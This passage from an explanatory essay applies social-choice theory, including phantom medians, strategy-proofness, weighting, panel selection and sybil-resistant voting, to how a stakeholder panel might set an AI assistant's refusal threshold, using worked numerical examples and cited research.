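4, 9, 10, 10, 10, **19**, 99, 500, 500, 500, 999.

Five reports can't fill the six lowest places by themselves, so the result is never below 10. By the same reasoning, it is never above 500. Within these limits, the rule gives the same result as the plain median.

The extra phantoms make the rule inefficient, because the system would use a ratio of 10 even if all five members wanted 5. The legal limit is meant to override the panel in this way, presumably to protect people who aren't on it. There is still no legal threshold that all five members would prefer to the one chosen.

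A developer could achieve the same result by refusing reports outside the range, but phantoms let members state what they really want, so the developer can see when the whole panel disagrees with the law. Phantoms can also set a default within the limits. For example, two phantoms at 10, two at 30 and two at 500 keep the ratio at 30 unless at least four members want to move it in the same direction, and they always keep it within the legal range.

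### Evenly spaced phantoms

A designer with no particular default in mind might spread the phantoms evenly, putting the panel's four at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the threshold scale from 0 to 1. Jennings and colleagues prove that even spacing gives the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional, meaning that if some members report 0 and the rest report 1, the outcome equals the share who report 1.

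Proportionality makes much less sense for refusals than for dividing a budget between two projects, where it works well because each camp directs its share of the money. If two members wanted the system to refuse everything and three wanted it to answer everything, the rule would set the threshold at 0.6. The system would refuse only requests with at least a 60% chance of being harmful, and neither camp would get anything like its share.

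Even spacing also has a welfare justification. Suppose the designer wants to minimise the total squared distance between the outcome and the members' peaks, and thinks each peak is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, independently of the others. Jennings and colleagues show that, among anonymous and efficient strategy-proof rules, evenly spaced phantoms minimise this total both on average and in the worst case.

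The best positions for the phantoms depend on how distance is measured. With plain distance and an odd-sized panel, half the phantoms go at each end, which gives the ordinary median. With cubed distance, which penalises large misses more heavily, the formula puts four phantoms at about 0.33, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.67. A designer who worries more about leaving someone far from their peak would therefore place the phantoms closer to the middle, which makes the outcome harder to move.

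None of this helps the designer choose a scale. These are the same phantoms that strategic averaging produced, so the panel's threshold again ranges from 0.005 to 0.20 depending on the scale. The threshold scale also assumes that every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is hard to believe. If it were true, half of all stakeholders would want a threshold above 0.5, meaning that they considered a mistaken refusal worse than a harmful answer.

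### Phantoms fitted to expected reports

A designer who has some idea of how ratios are spread can do better than even spacing. Gershkov and colleagues work out which phantoms give the highest expected total benefit when members' ratios are independent draws from a known distribution. For any ratio *x*, let *L* be the average of all ratios below *x* in that distribution and *H* the average of all those above it. Before the rule may settle at or below *x*, the share of members with ratios below *x* should be at least

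(*H* − *x*) / (*H* − *L*).

When exactly this share of the panel is below *x*, the best estimate of the panel's average ratio is *x*. Each member's loss is a linear function of *r*, so the threshold with the lowest total loss is the one that suits the average ratio. The designer can't average the reports because members would exaggerate, so the formula estimates the average from how many members are on each side of *x*. Members have no reason to misstate which side they are on. The formula requires this share to fall as *x* rises, which holds for many common distributions.

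Suppose the designer thinks ratios are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, so that a ratio between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. For *x* = 100, *L* is about 21.5 and *H* about 391. The required share is therefore 291/369.5, or 79%, which means four members out of five. Solving for the ratios at which the required share equals 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% puts the phantoms at about 92, 239, 437 and 689. The nine figures are then

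4, 9, 19, 92, **99**, 239, 437, 689, 999,

so the panel adopts the health agency's ratio and a threshold of 0.01.

This result is stricter than the plain median because a few very high ratios raise the expected average. If the designer extends the distribution to 10,000, the lowest phantom moves to about 840 and the panel's ratio rises from 99 to about 840, even though no member has changed its report. The result therefore depends heavily on how common extremely high ratios are, which the designer has the least evidence about. The calculation also treats a unit of loss as equal for every member, which some may dispute.

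For a large consultation, a single fixed majority does almost as well. Gershkov and colleagues show that this majority should equal the share of people whose ratios are below the average. With the distribution from 1 to 1,000, the average is about 145 and 72% of people are below it, so the rule would adopt the ratio that 72% of respondents do not exceed. When they apply this to votes that depend on income, using the levels of inequality found in Western democracies, the best majorities are between 58% and 68%.

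Independence is a strong assumption, because news of a serious attack could raise every stakeholder's ratio at once. Gershkov and colleagues extend their analysis to such shared influences and find that a fixed majority is then no longer close to ideal, however large the group. The required majority has to fall along the scale, as it does with phantoms at several different points. *Optimal Voting Mechanisms on Generalized Single-Peaked Domains* (Rachidi, 2025) finds the best strategy-proof rules for a much wider class of preferences, and these also consist of yes-or-no votes with flexible majorities.

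*Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) gives a simpler result for a short menu of options. If members' types are uniformly distributed, the best number of phantoms on each option is proportional to the share of members expected to like that option best. A member's type in that model corresponds to the cost ratio here, so the result again assumes that ratios are spread evenly on an ordinary scale.

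### Changing the scale

A median with phantoms stays independent of the scale only if the designer converts the phantoms along with the reports. A phantom at a ratio of 30 must move to a threshold of 1/31, or about 0.032. If a developer switched the form to thresholds and put the phantom in the middle of the new scale, at 0.5, it would correspond to a ratio of 1 instead of 30.

Even phantoms at the ends of the scale need care when a form switches from ratios to thresholds, because a high ratio means a low threshold. Suppose the form asks for ratios, and the software puts three phantoms at the top of the scale and one at the bottom, giving the panel a ratio of 99. If the form switches to thresholds and the software stays the same, the three phantoms become lenient and the ratio drops to 9. The system would then answer requests with a 9% chance of harm, although it previously refused requests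 with a 1% chance.

The safest practice is to record every phantom as a cost ratio and convert it to a classifier score when needed. The developer can then retrain or recalibrate the classifier without changing the phantoms. If it recorded them as raw scores instead, each retraining could change the rule without anyone deciding to.

### Panels that change size

The number of phantoms has to change when the number of members does. Suppose the panel grows from five members to nine but keeps its four phantoms, two at 30 and one at each end. There are now thirteen figures, and the median is the seventh. Six members and one strict phantom are enough to raise the ratio above 30, so the required majority has fallen from four-fifths to two-thirds.

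Jennings and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call a grading curve. It is a single increasing function *g* that assigns an outcome to every share of the panel from 0 to 1. For a panel of *n*, the phantoms are at

*g*(0), *g*(1/*n*), *g*(2/*n*), …, *g*(1).

Here *g*(*s*) is the ratio the panel would adopt if a share *s* of its members reported the strictest possible ratio and everyone else reported the most lenient. The curve that matches the default of 30 gives the most lenient ratio for shares up to 20%, 30 for shares between 20% and 80%, and the strictest ratio for shares of 80% or more. With nine members, one phantom at the lenient end cancels one at the strict end, leaving six phantoms at 30 and one at each end. Changing the ratio then takes eight members, the smallest number that is at least 80% of nine. If the teachers' group left the original panel, the curve would put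 three phantoms at 30, and all four remaining members would have to agree on the direction of a change.

A curve that doesn't depend on the size of the panel also gives consistent results when panels are combined. If two panels using it both arrive at a ratio of 50, a combined panel with the same reports will too. Jennings and colleagues prove that, among anonymous strategy-proof rules, only those with such a curve have this property. When every outcome on the scale is possible, the property also ensures that nobody can gain by not taking part.

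Without a common curve, a member can gain by staying away. Suppose a developer uses the plain median for five members but, out of caution, adopts the strictest report whenever only four take part. With all five present, the ratio is 19. If the biosecurity group stays away, the ratio rises to 99, the health agency's report, which the biosecurity group much prefers. Each rule is strategy-proof on its own, but switching between them based on turnout gives the group a reason to be absent.

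### Stakeholders with unequal weights

A developer may want some stakeholders to count for more, perhaps because they represent more people. The easiest way is to enter their reports several times. If the health agency has a weight of three and the others have a weight of one each, the seven figures are 4, 9, 19, **99**, 99, 99 and 999, and the median rises from 19 to 99.

The agency still has no reason to misreport, because it casts three identical votes, and three people with its preferences couldn't gain by misreporting together. Jennings and colleagues show that a designer can combine weights with phantoms by applying the same grading curve to shares of the total weight instead of shares of the membership. With a total weight of seven, the default curve puts four phantoms at 30 and one at each end, so changing the ratio takes members with a combined weight of at least six.

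Three strict phantoms and one lenient one would also have moved the panel from 19 to 99, but that rule favours whichever members turn out to be strict, whereas extra weight favours the health agency whatever ratio it chooses. If the agency later decided on a ratio of 5, its three votes would pull the outcome down. Under the plain median, a member with more than half the total weight always decides the outcome. As with phantoms, the developer must set the weights without looking at the reports.

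### Who places the phantoms, and when

Whoever chooses the phantoms has a great deal of power. With five members, five permitted thresholds and four phantoms, a formula from Gershkov and colleagues gives 70 possible rules. All of them are anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

A designer who has already seen the reports can produce any ratio from 4 to 999 by putting all four phantoms at that ratio. The rule would still look legitimate, but the designer alone would have made the decision.

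Members would also lose their reason to be honest if the phantoms depended on their reports. Suppose a developer tried to be fair by placing all four phantoms at the average of the reported ratios. The average always lies between the lowest and highest reports, so it would be the outcome, and the biosecurity group could again get its 999 by reporting 4,864. The developer therefore has to fix the phantoms before the first report arrives. It should also publish them then, because members who can't check when it chose the phantoms have little reason to believe that honesty is safe.

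The same problem can arise more slowly if a developer fits the phantoms to last year's reports. A member who expects this may exaggerate now to influence next year's rule. A developer could more safely estimate the distribution from people outside the panel, such as a separate sample of users.

A regulator is the natural choice to set floors and ceilings, since the panel has no authority to change these limits. Gershkov and colleagues suggest that outside bodies whose approval a legislature needs can be seen as phantoms. The comparison works only if such a body commits to its position before seeing the panel's reports. A regulator that states its ratio after seeing them is acting as another member, possibly one with a veto.

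The other phantoms are harder to assign because the developer has a commercial interest in the threshold, and members who know their own peaks will favour phantoms on their own side. One sensible approach is to settle the required majorities before choosing the members, when it is less clear who will benefit. People can then debate whether two members out of five should be able to insist on more caution, or whether a change should need four, without knowing which ratio their answer will produce. Any later change to the phantoms should take effect only in the next round of reports after the developer publishes it.

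## What the median ignores

Wherever the designer places the phantoms, a report counts the same no matter how far it lies from the outcome, so the rule can't weigh how much each member stands to lose. Anyone who wants the threshold with the lowest total loss will see this as a serious flaw.

### Two thresholds with the lowest total cost

Let *H* be the number of harmful requests that the system answers at a given threshold, and *B* the number of harmless ones that it refuses. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs every stakeholder one unit. Stakeholder *i* then loses *rᵢ* × *H* + *B*, and the *n* stakeholders together lose

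*n* × (*r̄* × *H* + *B*),

where *r̄* is the average of their ratios. This is *n* times what one person with a ratio of *r̄* would lose, so the best threshold is 1/(1 + *r̄*). The panel's average is 226, which gives 0.0044.

Now suppose instead that each stakeholder's two costs add up to one. Refusing a harmless request costs stakeholder *i* 1/(1 + *rᵢ*), which is the same number as the peak *tᵢ*, and answering a harmful one costs 1 − *tᵢ*. The total is

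*n* × [(1 − *t̄*) × *H* + *t̄* × *B*],

where *t̄* is the average peak. One person with a peak of *t̄* would rank thresholds in the same way, so the best threshold is the average of the five peaks, 0.072.

The second optimum is sixteen times the first, and neither equals the median of 0.05. The toxin question that scores 0.03 falls between the two optima, so the right decision on it depends on the scaling, even though the members' views are the same under both. With the first scaling, the panel's total loss is 33.9 units if the system answers and 4.85 if it refuses, so it should refuse. With the second, the loss is 0.14 if it answers and 0.35 if it refuses, so it should answer.

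Both optima are weighted averages of the ratios. If refusing a harmless request causes stakeholder *i* a loss of *wᵢ*, the best ratio for the group is the average of the *rᵢ* with weights *wᵢ*. With suitable weights, any ratio between 4 and 999 can be best, including the median's 19. The reports contain no information about the weights, because multiplying both of a person's losses by ten leaves their ratio unchanged. Elkan observed that a single ratio settles each person's decisions, which is convenient for the form, but the ratio doesn't show how much those decisions matter to that person.

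Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. The first scaling makes sense if a mistaken refusal is roughly the same nuisance to everyone, but an app developer may lose a customer over one while a biosecurity group loses nothing. The second gives each member the same total stake, much as an election gives each citizen one vote, so it assumes that a harmful answer cannot matter far more to one member than to another. Neither seems obviously right for a refusal panel. The objection to the median is weaker than it first looks because the median's critics disagree with each other by a factor of sixteen, though they agree that intensity should count for something.

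### Why the developer can't just ask

Even if the panel settled on one of these scalings, it couldn't find the optimum by averaging members' reports, because members gain by exaggerating. It also couldn't rely on members to say how large their units are. The health agency ranks thresholds the same way whether its two costs are 1 and 99 or 10 and 990. If reporting the second pair led to a stricter threshold, the agency would report that pair even if the first were true.

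*The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) uses this kind of argument to show that a rule that keeps people honest can use only the order of their preferences, while an efficient rule has to respond to how strong those preferences are. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) traces the conflict to voters' incentive to exaggerate how strongly they feel. Both papers use a weaker standard of honesty than strategy-proofness, under which telling the truth only has to be best on average, given what each person expects of the others. Even under this standard, the panel can't use the strength of its members' preferences.

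Payments would solve the problem in theory. Suppose 100 requests score 0.02, and a unit of loss is worth a dollar to every member. If the system answers them, the app developer, the teachers and the civil-liberties group are better off by $90, $80 and $60 than if it refuses. The health agency is worse off by $100 and the biosecurity group by $1,900. Refusal has the larger total, so the system refuses. Without the biosecurity group, the others would have chosen to answer, by $230 to $100. The group therefore pays $130, the others' net loss from the refusal. Reporting a stake of a million dollars wouldn't change the decision or the payment, and if the group's real stake were only $50, exaggerating it to get a refusal would mean paying $130 to avoid a $50 loss.

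Jennings and colleagues note that these Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms are efficient and strategy-proof when side payments are possible. Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013) point out in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* that payments are impossible or undesirable in many settings. A refusal panel is surely one of them. Payments compare members' preferences in dollars, so a company would count for more than a patients' charity that cared just as much.

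### How much the median can lose

Computer scientists have worked out how far a strategy-proof rule can fall short when there are no payments. They usually describe the problem as placing a facility, such as a library, on a street where each resident wants it close to home. Procaccia and Tennenholtz began this research, and *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) summarises what followed.

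If each member's loss is the distance between the outcome and their peak, the median gives the lowest possible total loss. Raising or lowering the threshold from the middle report takes it further from at least three of the five members and closer to at most two, by the same amount each. If the loss is the squared distance, so that being twice as far away is four times as bad, the average gives the lowest total, and Feldman and Wilf proved that the median's total is never more than twice that.

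The factor of two arises when two members have peaks at 0 and 1. The squared distances to their peaks add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 at the midpoint, but to 1 at either peak. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule without a random element can guarantee a smaller factor. A rule that did would have to choose some point *y* strictly between 0 and 1. If the second member's true peak were *y*, the rule would have to choose a point strictly between 0 and *y*. But that member could report 1 and get *y*, so the rule wouldn't be strategy-proof.

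The panel is well inside this limit. On the threshold scale, the median's total squared distance is 9% above the minimum, and on the ratio scale it is 28% above.

Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, study how much averaging loses when people report strategically. The loss has no limit in general, but if the possible outcomes are confined to a box, it grows at most in proportion to the number of voters. When the panel averages strategically reported thresholds, the outcome is 0.20 and the total squared distance is four times the minimum. When it averages ratios on a form that accepts values up to 1,000, the outcome is 200 and the total is within 1% of the minimum. If the form accepts ratios up to 5,000, the outcome is 999 and the total is five times the minimum. The median does worse than averaging ratios with the 1,000 cap, but it doesn't depend on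 someone happening to choose a good cap.

A lottery has a better guarantee than the median for squared distance. With probability one half, it adopts the average, and otherwise it adopts the peak reported by a randomly chosen member. Someone who shifts their report by *d* moves the average by *d*/*n*, so their expected gain is at most *d*/(2*n*). But the lottery has a 1/(2*n*) chance of adopting their own report, which is now wrong by *d*, so their expected loss is *d*/(2*n*). Anyone who cares only about expected distance therefore can't gain by misreporting. Chan and colleagues guarantee an expected total of at most 1.5 times the minimum, but it is always exactly 1.5 times, so for this panel the lottery does worse than the median. It would also give the biosecurity group's 0.001 and the app developer's 0.20 a one-in-ten chance each, which would be hard to explain to users.

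These bounds are less reassuring than they sound because the losses of stakeholders who reason by expected cost aren't proportional to distance or squared distance. In the cost model, the median's worst mistake under the first scaling is on requests scoring just under 0.05, where answering costs the panel nearly 12 times as much as refusing. Under the second scaling, its worst mistake is on requests scoring exactly 0.05, where refusing costs about 1.5 times as much as answering. The multiple has no upper limit under the first scaling. If the biosecurity group's true ratio were 1,000,000, answering the toxin question would cost more than 6,000 times as much as refusing it, and the median would still be 0.05.

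### Harm that falls on a few people

The median doesn't move when one stakeholder's true ratio goes from 100 to 1,000,000. For any single request, it works like a majority vote on whether to answer. *One Man, One Bid* points out that majority voting is inefficient when the average and median valuations support opposite decisions. In the toxin question, the civil-liberties group, which holds the median position, is 0.4 units better off if the system answers, but stakeholders are on average 5.8 units worse off. Harm concentrated on a minority tends to produce this pattern. If a certain kind of answer helps stalkers, their victims bear nearly all of the harm, while everyone else mainly notices the refusals.

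*Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021), a survey, distinguishes utilitarian welfare, which adds up members' distances from their peaks, from egalitarian welfare, which depends only on the worst-off member. The median can leave the worst-off member up to twice as far from their peak as the best outcome would, and again no strategy-proof rule without randomisation has a better guarantee. On the ratio scale, the panel comes close to that limit. The biosecurity group is 980 away from the median, while a ratio of about 500 would leave nobody more than 498 away. On the threshold scale, however, the worst-off member is the app developer, and the egalitarian outcome is a threshold of 0.10. A panel that wants to protect its worst-off member therefore has to decide which end of the scale that member is on.

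A designer who worries about rare or catastrophic harm can add strict phantoms or a floor under the ratio, but the system will then refuse more harmless requests. Suppose that 2,000 of a day's requests score between 0.01 and 0.05, with an average of 0.02, and that 10,000 score between 0.001 and 0.01, with an average of 0.003. Adding three strict phantoms and one lenient one would tighten the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which blocks 40 more harmful requests and refuses 1,960 more harmless ones, or 49 for each harmful one. Tightening it again to 0.001 blocks 30 more harmful requests and refuses 9,970 more harmless ones, or 332 for each harmful one. At the average ratio of 226, the first step is worth taking and the second isn't. At a ratio of about 13, which corresponds to the average threshold, neither step is worth taking.

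If the classifier's scores are calibrated, requests scoring between 0.001 and 0.01 include between 99 and 999 harmless ones for each harmful one. These bounds hold whatever the traffic and however good the classifier is. A more accurate classifier helps by giving fewer requests scores in that range.

Strict phantoms also don't account for how much a minority has at stake. They depend only on the number of members above a given ratio, so a lone stakeholder facing catastrophe gets no protection from a rule that requires two. Lowering the requirement to one gives the same power to any member who is merely very cautious. Strict phantoms also protect only people who fear harmful answers. The biologists who couldn't use Fable 5 for professional work were a minority too, and a stricter rule would have made things worse for them.

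For catastrophic harm, a floor set outside the panel is probably the better of the two, because it doesn't depend on how many members share the concern. But someone still has to choose the number. A floor of 1,000,000 means a threshold of one in a million, and Kaur calculates that ruling out a harm rate that high would take about three million test prompts without a harmful result.

### When a high ratio reflects knowledge

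So far, the five ratios have stood for five sets of values, but they may also reflect different evidence. For example, the biosecurity group may have reported 999 because it has studied attempted attacks and found that a model's answer helps more often than the other members suppose. In that case, the median ignores evidence that would have changed the other members' reports.

The median's guarantee also weakens, because it assumes that members know their own peaks. If the health agency would raise its ratio after seeing the biosecurity group's evidence, the peak it reports beforehand differs from the one it would have with that evidence.

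When members hold pieces of evidence about the same fact, averaging has the advantage of using all of them. Suppose five people honestly report independent estimates, each equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of the truth. The variance of the median is then just over twice that of the average. (If a few estimates are wildly wrong, the median can be the more accurate of the two.)

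Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, compares the average and the median when members are strategic, hold private information, and have preferences that depend partly on what the others know. Rosar finds that the average gives higher total welfare than the median if information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the best set of admissible reports. This holds for any number of members and however much their preferences depend on each other's information. For large groups, it also holds for a general class of other distributions. *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations* had earlier studied a similar problem, with voting rights at the European Central Bank as one application.

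The condition on admissible reports is demanding, because a designer must know roughly how the information is distributed to choose the best limits. For cost ratios that run from 4 to 999, the designer may not know the distribution to within a factor of ten. Rosar's result is a good reason not to treat the median as the best rule for pooling evidence, but a weaker reason to average the ratios of a small panel whose members also disagree about values.

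Groups sometimes settle on the median even when no rule requires it. In *Same Process, Different Outcomes* (2015), groups played a game in which a buyer bids for a company. When members disagreed, they tended to adopt the median proposal rather than the best one. The groups did better than individuals in a simple version of the task but worse in a harder one. A middle position is a reasonable compromise between values, but being in the middle is not evidence that it is true.

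### Committees that weigh errors differently

Members could tell each other what they know before they vote. But someone who wants a strict threshold might overstate the danger, and someone who wants a lenient one might understate it. Experiments suggest that most people are more honest than this.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) varied whether group members' interests conflicted and whether the group decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the three voting rules led to clearly different results. When members could talk first, they consistently revealed their private information, the differences shrank, and decisions improved under every rule.

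In that study, members didn't know each other's preferences and could chat freely, both of which may encourage honesty. Le Quement and Marcin (2017), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, removed both features in an experiment with 384 students in Bonn. Committees of three had to decide whether a hidden jar was red or blue. Some members lost 150 tokens if the committee got a red jar wrong and 30 if it got a blue one wrong, and for others the losses were reversed. Because one error lost them five times as much as the other, members should have chosen the colour with the larger loss whenever its probability was above 1/6. Each member privately saw one ball, which matched the jar 70% of the time, then announced a colour and voted.

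In mixed committees, where everyone knew who favoured which colour, theory predicts that the odd member out will send messages that carry no information, for instance by always announcing their favoured colour or picking one at random. But minority members who saw a ball of the other colour lied about it only 21.9% of the time. The rate was 14.9% for majority members and 10.2% in committees whose members all favoured the same colour. Lying raised the average payoff in such rounds from about 47 tokens to 59. The other members gave a minority member's message about as much weight as anyone else's. Mixed committees earned 5% less on average than those in which everyone saw all three balls, but the difference was only marginally significant.

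This is encouraging, but the stakes were small and lying became slightly more common over the rounds. About 18% of participants lied consistently, and they also best understood how to vote in their own interest. Professional advocates are likely to be more like this group than like the other 82%.

The votes also show how badly people apply a cost ratio by themselves. When one ball out of three matched a member's favoured colour, its probability was 30%, well above 1/6, yet members voted for it only about 35% of the time. Most went with the majority of the balls, as if the two errors were equally bad. The developer should therefore use refusal panel members' ratios to calculate verdicts on individual requests, rather than expect members to do it themselves.

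### Evidence first, then the vote

The best remedy is to split each stakeholder's cost ratio, *rᵢ*, into a probability that evidence can inform and a value judgement. The probability, *s*, is the chance that a harmful answer leads to a serious injury that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The value judgement, *vᵢ*, is the number of mistaken refusals that stakeholder *i* would accept to prevent one such injury. Then *rᵢ* = *s* × *vᵢ*.

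Suppose the biosecurity group believes *s* is 1 in 20 and the other four believe it is 1 in 200. Their reported ratios then imply the following values.

| Panel member | Reported ratio | Believed chance of injury | Refusals accepted per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developer | 4 | 1 in 200 | 800 |
| Teachers' group | 9 | 1 in 200 | 1,800 |
| Civil-liberties group | 19 | 1 in 200 | 3,800 |
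| Health agency | 99 | 1 in 200 | 19,800 |
| Biosecurity group | 999 | 1 in 20 | 19,980 |

The health agency and the biosecurity group have almost the same values, and the tenfold gap between their ratios comes from a disagreement about facts. If the panel examines the evidence and concludes that the biosecurity group is right, every other member's ratio rises tenfold, the median becomes 190, and the threshold becomes about 0.005. If it concludes that the others are right, the median stays at 19. A vote on the original ratios gives a median of 19 in both cases.

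The panel should therefore agree on *s* first, then take the median of the *vᵢ*. Multiplying every value by the same *s* doesn't change their order, so the same member remains the median. If later evidence puts *s* at 1 in 50, the developer can raise the ratio to 76 and tighten the threshold to 0.013 without another vote. The same approach works for the size of the harm and for what a refused user loses.

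Rosar's comparison is more relevant to the first step than to the second. Averaging experts' estimates of *s* within agreed limits is reasonable, since the developer can check their past estimates against what happened. The second step still needs the median because nobody can check values this way.

A member who rejects the agreed *s* can adjust the reported *vᵢ* to compensate. If the panel settled on 1 in 200 and the biosecurity group still believed 1 in 20, the group would have to report 199,800 to ask for a ratio of 999. That report would truthfully express the threshold the group wants, but it would no longer reflect only the group's values, so the developer shouldn't reuse it after *s* changes. To catch such cases, the form can show members the ratio their answer implies and ask whether they accept the estimate behind it.

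The separation works best for harms with plenty of past data, such as fraud or common kinds of malware. No one has data on how often a model's answer leads to an engineered pandemic, and experts who have read the same reports may still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. The developer can at least calculate the threshold for the low, middle and high estimates and show all three to the panel before it votes.

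## Ways to influence the result that these rules leave open

Taking the median protects a panel only against members misreporting their ratios, even if the panel first agrees on the evidence. The proof assumes that the list of members, the number of reports each submits and the classifier's scores are fixed, and that members care only about the threshold. Someone who can change the list, the number of reports or the scores can shift the result even if every member reports their true ratio.

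### Choosing the panel

Suppose the developer invites two more members, a hospital network with a ratio of 200 and a poison-control centre with a ratio of 500. The seven ratios are now 4, 9, 19, 99, 200, 500 and 999, so the median is 99 and the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.01. If the developer had instead invited two software firms with ratios of 2 and 3, the median would have been 9 and the threshold 0.10. Each pair of new members on the same side of the median moves it one place in that direction. Removing the app developer and the teachers' group from the original five members would also raise the median to 99.

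Elkind and colleagues call this control, meaning that the organiser of a vote adds or removes voters to get a particular result. Under some voting rules, such as the Borda count, working out whom to remove is computationally hard even when preferences are single-peaked. Under the median, the organiser only has to sort the expected ratios and count. Many organisations have made their positions public, so the organiser can often guess their ratios before inviting them.

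An invitation list that keeps growing after members' positions are known is a warning sign. The developer can also publish what the result would be if two extra members joined on one side or the other. For the original panel, those results are 9 and 99, a range so wide that the choice of members matters about as much as what they report.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample of the people affected, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect their representatives. A random draw stops the organiser from picking the panel, but the panel needs to be fairly large. If 30% of the population want a ratio of at least 99, they will have a majority on 16% of five-member panels, but on only about 0.1% of 51-member panels. Someone also has to decide which population to draw from. Regular users of an assistant may well want a more lenient threshold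 than people who never use it but could be harmed by its answers.

### Extra accounts

Members can add themselves to an open consultation, so one group can report more than once. If the biosecurity group submits its 999 from two extra email accounts, the seven reports are 4, 9, 19, 99, 999, 999 and 999, and the median is 99. With four extra accounts, the median is 999, which is what the group wants. The app developer could get its ratio of 4 in the same way. Neither has to exaggerate, because the extra reports are enough to move the median.

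A rule is false-name-proof if submitting one honest report is always best, even for someone who could submit many. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, worked out which rules have this property. If the rule must also be anonymous and efficient, all *n* − 1 phantoms must be at a single point that stays the same however many people take part. The rule adopts that point if it lies between the lowest and highest reports. Otherwise, the rule adopts the report closest to that point.

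The phantoms can't move when reports are added, because someone could then gain by opening a second account. Suppose two people want ratios of 40 and 60 and the single phantom is at 30, so the median is 40. If the rule for three reports had its two phantoms at 100, the second person could report 60 twice. The five figures would be 40, 60, 60, 100 and 100, and the median would rise to 60. With both phantoms still at 30, the figures would be 30, 30, 40, 60 and 60, and the median would stay at 40.

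This protection has a serious drawback. With every phantom at 30, ten thousand people who want a ratio of 10 can't lower the result if one person wants 50. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) cites a theorem showing that the problem is more general. For any efficient false-name-proof rule, there is another that participants like equally well and that depends only on which ratios people reported, not on how many people reported each one.

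The 2011 paper also measures how much worse than the median a false-name-proof rule can be. Suppose 99 people want a threshold of 0.10, one wants 0.001, and the false-name-proof rule in use always adopts the strictest report. The total distance between the result and people's peaks is then 99 times what it would be under the median. For every false-name-proof rule, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of participants, and adding a lottery doesn't prevent this. Legal limits are compatible with false-name-proofness, because the designer can add one phantom at the floor and one at the ceiling without giving anyone a reason to open more accounts.

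### Phantoms against fake voters

A developer that wants to give each person one vote can accept a weaker guarantee. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues add phantoms at the current ratio before taking the median, in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020). They want the rule to be safe, meaning that the result always lies between the current ratio and the median of all genuine stakeholders, including those who don't respond. They also want the genuine respondents to be able to move the ratio anywhere if they agree.

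Suppose there are 900 genuine stakeholders, 200 of whom don't respond, and 100 fake accounts. In the worst case, every fake account wants a change and every silent stakeholder opposes it. Safety therefore requires at least 300 phantoms, one for each fake account and silent stakeholder. But the 700 genuine respondents must still be able to outvote the fake accounts and phantoms together, which requires fewer than 600 phantoms, so any number from 300 to 599 works.

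In general, both goals are possible only if

3 × (fake share) + 2 × (silent share) < 1,

where both shares are fractions of all genuine stakeholders and fake accounts combined. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. If everyone responds, the method tolerates fake accounts up to one-third of the total, a limit that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) also reports. If half the stakeholders are silent, it fails even without any fake accounts. Turnout can be far lower than that, as in a city budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where only 7.5% of eligible voters took part.

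The condition is much easier to meet if those who respond are a random sample of the genuine stakeholders. In a large consultation, the condition then holds if fewer than a third of the submitted reports are fake, however low the turnout. But people with strong views are probably more likely to respond, and the developer still has to estimate the number of fake reports before it sets the number of phantoms.

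### How far a bloc can move the median

Whether the accounts are fake or belong to real people in an organised campaign, the same formula gives their effect on a plain median. Suppose a share *e* of all reports sits at the strict end of the scale. The other reports make up 1 − *e* of the total, and the median has half of the total below it. Counting from the lenient end, the result is therefore the

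0.5 / (1 − *e*)

quantile of the other reports. For a lenient bloc, the count starts at the strict end.

The next table applies this to a large consultation in which the other ratios are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000.

| Strict bloc's share of all reports | Quantile of the other reports | Ratio adopted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 32 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 46 | 0.021 |
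| 20% | 62.5% | 75 | 0.013 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 316 | 0.003 |

Once the bloc reaches half of all reports, it controls the result. Below that, its power depends on how much the others disagree. If everyone else wanted a ratio between 15 and 25, a 40% bloc couldn't push the result above 25.

### Flooded consultations

People do make such attempts in public consultations. In 2026, the US Labor Department asked for comments on a rule that would make it easier to put private equity and cryptocurrency into workplace retirement plans. Nearly 12,000 of the roughly 47,000 comments showed signs of coordination, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*. The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch* reports that these all supported the rule, followed one of five templates and arrived within one week. They had no email addresses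 or signatures, and some carried the names of people who had died. Nearly all of the roughly 30,000 opposing comments varied in wording and arrived over nine weeks. Democratic lawmakers asked for a federal investigation in September (Hoff, 2026, *Dems Seek Probe Of Suspect Comments On DOL Proposal*).

A bloc of that size, about 26% of the total, would raise the ratio in the table's example from 32 to about 103 and lower the threshold to just under 0.01.

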